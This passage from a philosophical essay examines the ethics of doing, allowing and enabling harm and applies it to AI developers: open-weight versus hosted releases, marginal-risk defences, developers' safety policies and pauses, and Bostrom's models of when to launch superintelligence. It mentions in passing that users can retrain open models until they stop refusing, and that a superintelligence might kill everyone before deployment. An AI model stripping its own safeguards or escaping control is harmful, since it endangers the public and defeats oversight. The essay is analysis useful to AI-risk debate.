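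A review of *Responding to Global Poverty*, which defends the ranking, finds this explanation not entirely convincing, because working out who gives rise to cost already depends on how each person was causally involved. This objection is fair, but the ranking could be right even if the explanation fails. McMahan ended his own paper with a broader doubt. In a passage quoted in *Doing and Allowing*, he found it hard to believe that how an agent acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that would otherwise be lost. A defender of Quinn would answer that the constraint protects each person's say over his own life and does not measure the value of how someone acts.

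Barry, Lindauer and Øverland qualify this ranking in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), suggesting that enabling harm is closer to allowing it when other people benefit, but harder to justify than allowing it when the enabler benefits. A firefighter may move the net to save five strangers, but moving it to save his furniture would be much harder to justify. If the company with the sealed valve only enables the saboteur, it might be allowed to build once the disease kills 11 people a year, even though it could not build a plant that explodes by itself until the disease was much deadlier. The company's profits would do very little to justify building either plant.

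### Carts, rocks and compensation

The same study tested whether people outside philosophy treat enabling as a separate category. Its three experiments each recruited 240 Americans online. Each participant read one of eight stories, so 30 people judged each story. In the stories, John either pushes a cart that injures Tom, fails to stop a rolling cart, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. In half the stories, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily act otherwise. In the other half, he could not be expected to know.

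In the first experiment, participants had to call the case "doing harm" or "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Does he know? | "Allowing", two options | "Enabling", three options | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.2 |
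| Pushes the cart | No | 43% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Fails to stop it | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Fails to stop it | No | 93% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | No | 60% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Removes the rock | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Removes the rock | No | 80% | 63% | 2.5 |

When participants had only two labels to choose from, they disagreed more about the barrier cases than about the clear ones. When they could also choose "enabling", it was the most common answer for both kinds of barrier case. But the evidence for a separate category is weaker than Barry and colleagues suggest. In the case where John knowingly removes the rock, "enabling" received only one more response than "doing". And over half the participants said that John "enabled" the injury when he pushed the cart himself without knowing that Tom was there. Philosophers would not call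 this enabling. Some of the participants probably used the word to mean "did it, but wasn't to blame".

When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed about as much compensation for removing a barrier as for pushing the cart. When he did not know, they thought he owed no more for removing the barrier than someone who had failed to stop the cart. So knowledge seems to matter much more for those who enable harm than for those who do it. The participants were judging single injuries to one man, but if the pattern holds more widely, the responsibility of a company that makes a dangerous tool depends mainly on what it knew, or should have known, about how people would use it.

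### The person who acts last

The lawyers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré gave the classic account of how later choices affect causation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken and it catches fire. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré held that people trace a harm back through its causes until they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act, and normally go no further. An act done in ignorance or under threat does not have this effect. A saboteur who opens the valve therefore breaks the chain between the company and the deaths, but a cleaner tricked into opening it does not.

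The principle that adults are responsible for their own actions limits the responsibility of people who made those actions possible. Without some such principle, a shop that sold kitchen knives would be responsible for every stabbing committed with one.

The obvious objection is that people can often foresee what others will freely do. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery, and the court made the decorator pay. The thief acted as freely as the man with the petrol, but the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré could accept this result, because they recognised that a person may be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. On their account, the theft was the thief's because he acted freely, but the decorator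 could still have had a duty to prevent it.

Barry goes further where the supplier knows what will happen. If a rich country sells weapons to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his people, Barry thinks the country contributes to the harm by enabling it, and he regards knowingly providing the means as a particularly bad way to contribute. He also imagines a committee that votes to hire a man to break a rival's legs. The man freely chooses to do the job, but nobody would think his choice clears the members who voted to hire him.

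The two best-known philosophical accounts of complicity disagree about suppliers who do not share the wrongdoer's aim. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) bases complicity on a person's intention to take part in a collective act, so someone who joins in is accountable for what the group does even if her own contribution changed nothing. This explains why the committee members are accountable. It also means that a seller who only foresees that some unknown customer will commit a crime is not complicit in it, though she may be careless.

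Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They hold that a person can be complicit if she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to someone else's wrong. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong was, how voluntary and how central her contribution was, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and some of the food kept the killers in power. On this view, an agency that stayed was complicit but may still have been right to stay.

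Lepora and Goodin's account is more helpful for judging companies, which seldom want their customers to commit crimes but often know that some will. Its weakness is that so many people count as slightly complicit that calling someone complicit becomes a less serious charge. Moral judgments must then depend mostly on how much blame each person deserves.

### When the last to act is a machine

Harm can also pass from a designer to a victim through a machine, and it is doubtful that a machine's behaviour can break the causal chain as a free human act does. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers a driverless car taking a patient to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped. If the car stops, the patient will die. Woollard thinks the car must still stop, as a human driver would have to, and that the best explanation for this is that the constraint against doing harm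 protects the pedestrian.

When an ordinary car hits someone, the driver does the harm, even if he was too frightened to swerve, because we treat the car as an extension of his body. On Quinn's account, a train passenger kills because he controls the train and intends it to go on, but Woollard points out that the frightened driver has no such intention. She also imagines someone who could stop a log rolling towards his enemy but gladly leaves it alone because he wants it to hit, and he only allows the harm.

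No one has quite the same relation to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. The passenger chose the destination, and the programmers chose how the car responds to obstacles, perhaps years earlier. Woollard concludes that existing concepts may not settle who counts as doing what the car does, and that people may need to adopt a convention. She adds that some conventions would be better than others, and that it would be unacceptable to adopt one that required no one to stop for the pedestrian. She also discusses Sven Nyholm's proposal that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, it acts under their supervision and they can be held responsible much as a team leader can.

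Designers also lose part of the usual permission to allow harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an empty driverless car could save the crowd by driving into him. This would be too much to demand of a human driver. But if it is permissible to hit the motorcyclist at all, Woollard thinks the law could require the car to do it, because nobody would have to use her own body to protect the crowd. The programmers have to decide how the car will behave, and telling it to intervene need not take more work than telling it not to. So a company cannot defend a machine's failure to help just by calling it an omission.

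### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI developer can release a model in two main ways. In a hosted release, the model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can monitor its use and withdraw access. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run and alter a copy, and nobody can recall it. Developers often train both kinds of model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also filter a hosted model's requests and answers, but someone with her own copy of a model can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

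Suppose a developer switches off a filter on its hosted model to save money, and a criminal then uses the model to defraud pensioners. Because the developer had provided the filter and the filter needed constant upkeep, McMahan's test implies that the developer merely allowed the fraud, which is hard to believe. A man who lets go of his savage dog's leash also withdraws a barrier that he provided and that needed his effort, but he has not merely let the dog bite. McMahan designed his test for barriers against dangers that come from elsewhere, such as fires and diseases. It gives the wrong answer, as it did in Gallows, when the same person supplies both the danger and the barrier.

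If the criminal instead finds a way around a filter that is still running, he defeats a barrier he did not provide, so by the same test he does harm. The test does not cover the developer, who withdrew nothing. A user who strips the refusals out of an open-weight model also clearly does harm by this test, because he removes a working safeguard that someone else provided and that needs no further upkeep. The test does not cover that model's developer either. McMahan gives no factor for someone who supplies a safeguard together with the means of removing it.

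The test would classify publication as merely allowing harm, however dangerous the model was, if the secrecy of the parameters is treated as the real barrier. The developer removed that barrier by publishing them, but had also provided it and had to maintain it.

It is more natural to say that both developers enable the fraud by supplying a means, which makes the comparison between them less one-sided than it first appears. The hosted developer is in one way closer to the crime, because its own computers write the fraudulent letters during the fraud. In Woollard's terms, it is more like a driver, and the open-weight developer is more like a manufacturer that sold the car long ago. If the hosted developer learns what a customer is doing and keeps serving him, it is knowingly supplying a criminal.

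An open-weight developer cannot cut off users after release, but this does not excuse it, because it chose to give up that control. Similarly, a driver who jams the accelerator and jumps out of the car cannot excuse the crash by saying he was unable to brake. The developer must therefore justify the release in advance, taking into account all the misuse it could foresee, including misuse it would later want to prevent.

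There is still a good case for open weights. Researchers can examine the model, people can use it without sharing private information with a company, and no single firm decides what adults may ask. These benefits go largely to people other than whoever releases the model, which on Barry and colleagues' view makes enabling harm easier to justify. If the misuse is ordinary fraud, it also seems right to hold the fraudster mainly responsible, as Hart and Honoré would. How much the release helps the fraudster depends on what was already available elsewhere.

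Developers have less justification for relying on users' consciences when misuse could kill thousands. Suppose a million people download a model and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attempting such misuse. The developer would be right to trust any one of them, but the chance that at least one will try is about 63%. Whoever tries will act as freely as the stranger with the petrol, but before the release it is about as predictable that such a person will appear as it is that the breeze will. A developer that hosts the model for the same million people can still refuse the request when it comes, if its safeguards detect it.

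## Harm that someone else would have caused anyway

Developers who cannot rely on their users' consciences often use another defence, which is that if they don't build the technology, someone else will. Suppose a rival firm will build an identical plant on the same site if the company does not. The neighbours will then face a 1% chance of being killed each year, whatever the company decides. The company could be claiming any of these things:

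- Building is not wrong, because the harm would have come anyway.
- Building adds little or no harm.
- Building reduces the harm, because the rival's plant would be worse.

People who use the defence often move between these claims, although each needs different support.

### When a substitute is waiting

The simplest counterfactual test for separating doing harm from allowing it would clear the company of doing harm. On this test, a person does harm only if the harm would not have happened had she never existed. The test distinguishes pushing a man's head under water, when he would have lived without you, from failing to help a man who is already drowning and would have died anyway.

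The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two objections. In Kagan's, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The test therefore implies that the king killed him, though he only let him die. Asking instead what would have happened if the king had merely been absent avoids this result, but Howard-Snyder's objection still applies. In her example, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the man to death in the same way and at the same time. Both versions of the test imply that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Franz's act is no less wrong because Hans was ready to do it.

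Her other case challenges Bennett's test, which asks whether most of the things a person could have done would have led to the harm. An assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor, while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan fires and Victor dies. Most of Sassan's alternatives would also have left Victor dead, so Bennett's test seems to imply that he only let Victor die. Bennett replied that the result could be described more narrowly, as death from a bullet fired on Sassan's side of the street, which Sassan could easily have avoided. That kind of description doesn't help with Franz, because Hans would have copied him exactly, so only a description that mentions who did the torturing would separate the two deaths.

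Foot and Woollard avoid the problem by looking at the sequence of events that actually led to the harm. On their accounts, if the company's reactor explodes, the company has killed its neighbours rather than let them die, even if a rival was ready to build the same reactor.

Unruh suggested that the constraint against doing harm has no extra force when an act raises nobody's risk, as when someone swaps one loose rock for another. This view otherwise handles risk well, but it has trouble with Franz, who does not raise his victim's risk either, because Hans would have caused the harm anyway. Anyone who holds this view needs a baseline that leaves Hans out, perhaps the prospects the victim would have if nobody wronged him. That baseline seems right, but choosing it is partly a moral judgment, since it differs from what would in fact have happened.

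In Howard-Snyder's story, Sassan could also have turned his gun on Baxter. A company with a careless rival likewise has options besides building and standing aside. It could, for example, warn the town or ask the government to forbid both plants. The excuse that someone else will build is much weaker if the company makes no attempt to stop them.

### Making no difference

If building added no harm, a consequentialist would accept that as a sufficient defence. Jonathan Glover examined such claims in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He contrasted the consequentialist view with what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover suspected that people who follow the principle strictly care more about their own moral purity than about the victims.

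But Glover did not excuse people merely because each of them contributed only a little to a harm that many caused together. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice must still count as a fraction of a noticeable one.

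Derek Parfit considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group for whom it is true that the victim would have been unharmed if they had all acted differently. This view fits the case of two companies that both build dangerous plants when one plant would have been enough to endanger the town. It fits Franz less well, because Hans never did anything, and it does not settle what one firm should do when the other will certainly go ahead.

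"Someone else will" is a prediction, and it can be partly wrong. If there is an 80% chance that the rival will build, the company's plant adds 2 expected deaths a year instead of 10. If the rival is certain to build but needs three years to raise the money, the company's head start adds 30 expected deaths in total. These figures leave out the lives that either plant's cure would save. The company's decision may also affect whether the rival builds. Building the plant shows investors that the business is profitable, while publicly refusing because of the danger may frighten off the rival's bank.

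### When the substitute would be worse

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who is offered a job in weapons research. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal. Utilitarians would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that they treat him as a mere channel for producing outcomes and ignore his deepest commitments. That objection gives George a reason to hesitate, but it has little relevance to a company that wants to build the technology in question.

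Suppose the rival's plant would have a 3% yearly chance of an accident, and the site has room for only one plant. By building its safer plant first, the company can cut each neighbour's yearly risk from 3% to 1%. The constraint against doing harm gives little reason to object. Even if harm done counts twice as much as harm prevented (k = 2), the company's 10 expected deaths a year count as 20, fewer than the 30 it prevents. The company can also tell every neighbour that building was in her interest.

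The case changes if there is room for both plants. If the rival builds as planned, the neighbours' yearly risk from the two plants together is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or almost 4%. But the rival might follow the company's example and copy its safety valves. If that halved the rival's risk to 1.5%, the combined risk would be about 2.5%, which is lower than the 3% from the rival's planned plant alone. To keep the combined risk at 3%, the company would have to bring the rival's risk down to about 2%.

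A consequentialist would build if she expected the rival to halve its risk, because building would cause 10 expected deaths and prevent 15. Someone who accepts the constraint, with k at 2, might refuse, because she would count the 10 deaths the company causes as 20. She might still be persuaded to build, because the neighbours who would bear the new risk are also the people whom building would protect.

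In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue that people can sometimes, but not always, make an excessive risk permissible by pairing it with an act that reduces risk by the same amount. Their main practical example is carbon offsetting, in which someone emits greenhouse gas and pays for an equal reduction elsewhere. If the two cancel out, it is hard to identify anyone whom the pair of acts endangers. But someone who speeds through one village cannot make up for it by paying for a pedestrian crossing in another, because the crossing does not protect the people he endangered.

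A safety-minded AI developer is like the company in the version with two plants, because its models usually operate alongside its rivals' models rather than replacing them. If the danger is human extinction, any reduction in the risk from rivals at least benefits the people the developer endangers. But with fraud or cyberattacks, the people harmed by users of one model may not be the people protected by better filters on another.

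The offset is also less certain than the risk, because the developer's model exists once it is trained, while the improvement in other models depends on what rivals freely decide to do. A developer that says it is not responsible for its users' choices cannot consistently take full credit for its rivals' choices.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

The claim that a release adds little harm is now standard in the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave an influential version of it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that critics should assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An assessor identifies a threat, estimates how serious it already is and how good the existing defences are, then looks for evidence that open models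 make it worse. She also considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on misuse usually did not do all of this.

The method rightly avoids blaming a model for instructions that are in every public library. But it has a serious weakness, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack by no more than a tenth over its current level. Without anyone breaking the rule, ten releases at the limit would make the risk 2.6 times as high, and 25 would make it almost eleven times as high. Each developer could argue, like each of Glover's bandits, that its own contribution to the harm was small.

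If two developers are each about to release the same dangerous capability, and each treats the other's release as certain, each can show that its own release adds no risk, even though the two releases together create all of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, which concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. To judge whether such experts would otherwise be necessary, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot make the threshold harder to cross. However, a fixed baseline can hold a developer responsible for a danger that would remain without its model. It is therefore sensible to use a moving baseline, which includes competitors'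 newer models, to decide what one release changes, and a fixed one to decide whether the industry as a whole has gone too far.

Marginal assessments can also overlook how much sooner a harm begins. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that publishes the weights of a leading model today therefore brings uncontrolled access forward by about four months, even if others would soon have done the same. If misuse would kill 30 people a month, this would cause about 120 additional deaths. Banks and hospitals would also have four fewer months to repair the weaknesses that the model can find.

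How quickly competitors catch up with a closed frontier developer depends partly on that developer's own work, though it may treat their speed as independent of what it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). To the extent that distillation works, a leading developer that excuses itself by saying competitors would have caused the harm anyway has helped to create those competitors.

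### What developers promise about their rivals

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both take rival developers into account. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause development. Under that policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to following its industry-wide safety recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this has not yet happened.

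Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or would dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
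| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case that matters most for the defence, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

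If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small, it must publish a report that compares it with its competitors, sets out the benefits of continuing, and describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. These requirements make it harder to rely quietly on the excuse that others would have caused the harm anyway, and the one about regulation reflects the idea that a developer should try to change the situation it complains about. But the people who judge that excuse are still part of the company's governance.

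OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the current framework.

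If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its safety standards, since each would have to wait for another to do so. But if a developer without such a clause releases something reckless, all the others may relax their standards until they are only slightly safer than it is. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if OpenAI considers the combined effect of every developer's adjustments. If it considers only its own, the clause has the same weakness as other marginal assessments.

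### Safety-minded developers at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the fullest recent case for building the technology one fears. He argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models and is not fixed, so it matters who the developers are. He also claims that a careful company can lead its competitors to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

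The mechanism he describes works partly through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

This is plausible, since companies compete for engineers, but it is a chief executive's testimony about his own firm, with no measure of how much safer the rivals became. That measure is necessary because the company must offset both the risk from its own models and the effect of its presence on the speed of the race. Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise others' standards but also accelerates the field. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit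 that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate does not cover competitors, but a company moving at that speed puts pressure on them.

Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to a world in which it never existed. The simplest counterfactual test makes the same comparison, but it can give the wrong answer about what the company should do now. Perhaps Anthropic's founding sped up the race, but its withdrawal today would leave the field to less careful developers. Or perhaps its founding did good, but it would now do more good by stopping. A profitable company that closed because its product might kill everyone would attract enormous attention, and some regulators and employees of rival companies might act on the warning. The closure might equally be soon forgotten as customers moved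 to other companies. No company has tried this, so there is little evidence for either outcome.

Critics who believe in the constraint also object that if several gangs are planning to kill a man, another gang may not join in because its plan is slightly more likely to fail. Amodei could answer that his company doesn't intend to kill anyone and that AI has great benefits, so it is more like a surgeon attempting a dangerous operation on a dying patient. But a surgeon has the patient's consent, which AI developers lack. The gang comparison is too harsh about the motive, but it shows that a risk can be lower than the one rivals impose and still be unacceptable.

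### If the rivals agree to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. His November essay added an outline for legislation that would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help train its successors, The National reports. The legislation would also let authorities block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

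OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company had already argued that global standards would help solve collective action problems.

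These statements weaken the excuse that someone else would have caused the harm anyway, at least between the companies that made them. Suppose Franz and Hans each tell their commander that they would refuse to torture the prisoner if the other would refuse too. From then on, neither can excuse himself by treating the other's willingness to torture as fixed. They owe it to the prisoner to agree to refuse together, and if they don't try, each becomes partly responsible for the other's readiness to torture him.

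The pauses also show that a leading developer can wait alone for a while. Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares nonetheless closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous. Still, the company will not do everything alone. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

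Some critics think that pacing concedes too much. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, answered Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei argues in his essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This applies the same defence to countries. President Trump has argued similarly against strict rules, citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei's answer to Trump is to block chip exports to China, which would give American developers time to be careful.

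The excuse that a rival would have caused the harm anyway keeps most of its force when that rival has made no agreement. Amodei argues, as InfoCom reports, that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, so he wants a law. Until there is one, a developer that goes ahead because of such a rival can claim at most that it added little to the danger. It still has to justify its own model's risk, and whether the benefits are enough depends partly on how many people would die while it waited.

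## Weighing a new risk against deaths already happening

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might find cures for the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. Surgery may kill him, but if it works he gains many years of better health. Bostrom objects when critics compare AI development to Russian roulette, because anyone can survive that game by refusing to play.

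The plant and the disease had equal expected tolls, so the verdict depended on where the danger came from and who bore it. Bostrom's argument differs because he thinks a successful launch could benefit people so much that it would be worth a very large risk.

### How much risk a longer life is worth

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without a launch, people would live another 40 years on average, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (73) and the world's median age (just over 30). After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, so people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). A failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

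If p is the chance of failure, launching gives each person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years. It therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

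p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

These limits depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, which is still far above Aaronson's 2%.

Bostrom has since said that the simple model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it leaves out too much. For example, it omits people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He notes that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. A later version of the model therefore counts each extra year for less than the one before, at a rate typical of studies in health economics. Applied to the simple model, that rate lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. But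 someone with those preferences would also accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining life. Many people would surely refuse, so the rate probably understates how cautious they are.

### When to launch

A developer can also wait while the technology becomes safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while each person has a 1 in 40 chance per year of dying of something else. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded.

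Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, but an immediate launch would have had a 50% chance of killing them anyway, so the wait costs only about 1.25 points. Each further year brings a smaller reduction in risk, and after 9.4 years waiting no longer pays. The model gives these waiting times for other cases:

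| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is optimal in the model, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the optimal wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is optimal again.

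Rearranging Bostrom's equation for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which waiting should stop:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk declines. For a risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and p is about 19%. A developer that followed the model would therefore go ahead with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but among eight billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year, or about 550,000 a day, when the true figure is 170,000. The model spreads the risk of death evenly over time, but most people have a low risk now and a much higher one when they are old. With the current death rate of about 0.8% a year, waiting should stop when the new risk reaches about 6% rather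 than 19%. The 6% threshold would rise as today's population aged, but the model's shorter waits still look too short.

In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence to study. If such a system already exists and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that, the best pause is 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. He adds that testing during the pause is useful only if those in charge will act on a bad result. The strategy also assumes that the system is safe to study, but a system able to kill everyone might be able to do so before it is deployed.

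### Giving extra weight to harm

Bostrom gives equal weight to a year of life that the launch takes away and a year that it adds. Someone who accepts the constraint against doing harm would give more weight to the years lost. His paper does not do this, so the calculation here is an added illustration, not part of his argument.

A successful launch gives each person 1,360 extra years, while a failed one takes away 40. With the lost years multiplied by the harm weight k, the developer may launch only if

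(1 − p) × 1,360 > p × 40k, which means p < 1,360/(1,360 + 40k).

If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 20/(20 + 40k).

| Harm weight (k) | Highest acceptable risk if success brings 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.05% |

Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five others must set k above 5, and many people would set it much higher. But if the launch offers 1,400 years of life, even a k of 100 permits a one in four chance of killing everyone. Lowering that limit to 2% requires a k of about 1,700, or about 25 if success adds just 20 years. People who agree about the ethics of killing may therefore disagree about AI because they expect medicine to extend life by different amounts.

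Consequentialists reject the multiplier because they think a lost year is equally bad whatever caused it. Many people who accept the constraint also reject the multiplier, because it lets small benefits to enough people justify a killing. With k at 100, it would be permissible to kill a person with 40 years left to give a million and a half strangers one more day each. The multiplier also makes it twelve times worse to kill someone with 60 years left than someone with five, though hardly anyone thinks an old person's right to life is so much weaker. Applying k to deaths rather than years would solve the second problem but not the first.

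A defender of Bostrom could also object to the multiplier because the constraint protects people from being sacrificed for others, and here the people at risk are also the ones who stand to benefit. If the launch is in everyone's interest, k should perhaps be close to 1, as it arguably was when the plant would have cured a disease that threatened only its neighbours. This is the best reason for leaving k out, but it depends on the launch being a good prospect for each person and not just on average.

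### Whether humanity is one patient

People's prospects differ mainly by age. If success adds 20 years, someone with L years left gains from the launch only if the risk is below 20/(20 + L). For someone with 5 years left the limit is 80%, and for someone with 60 it is 25%.

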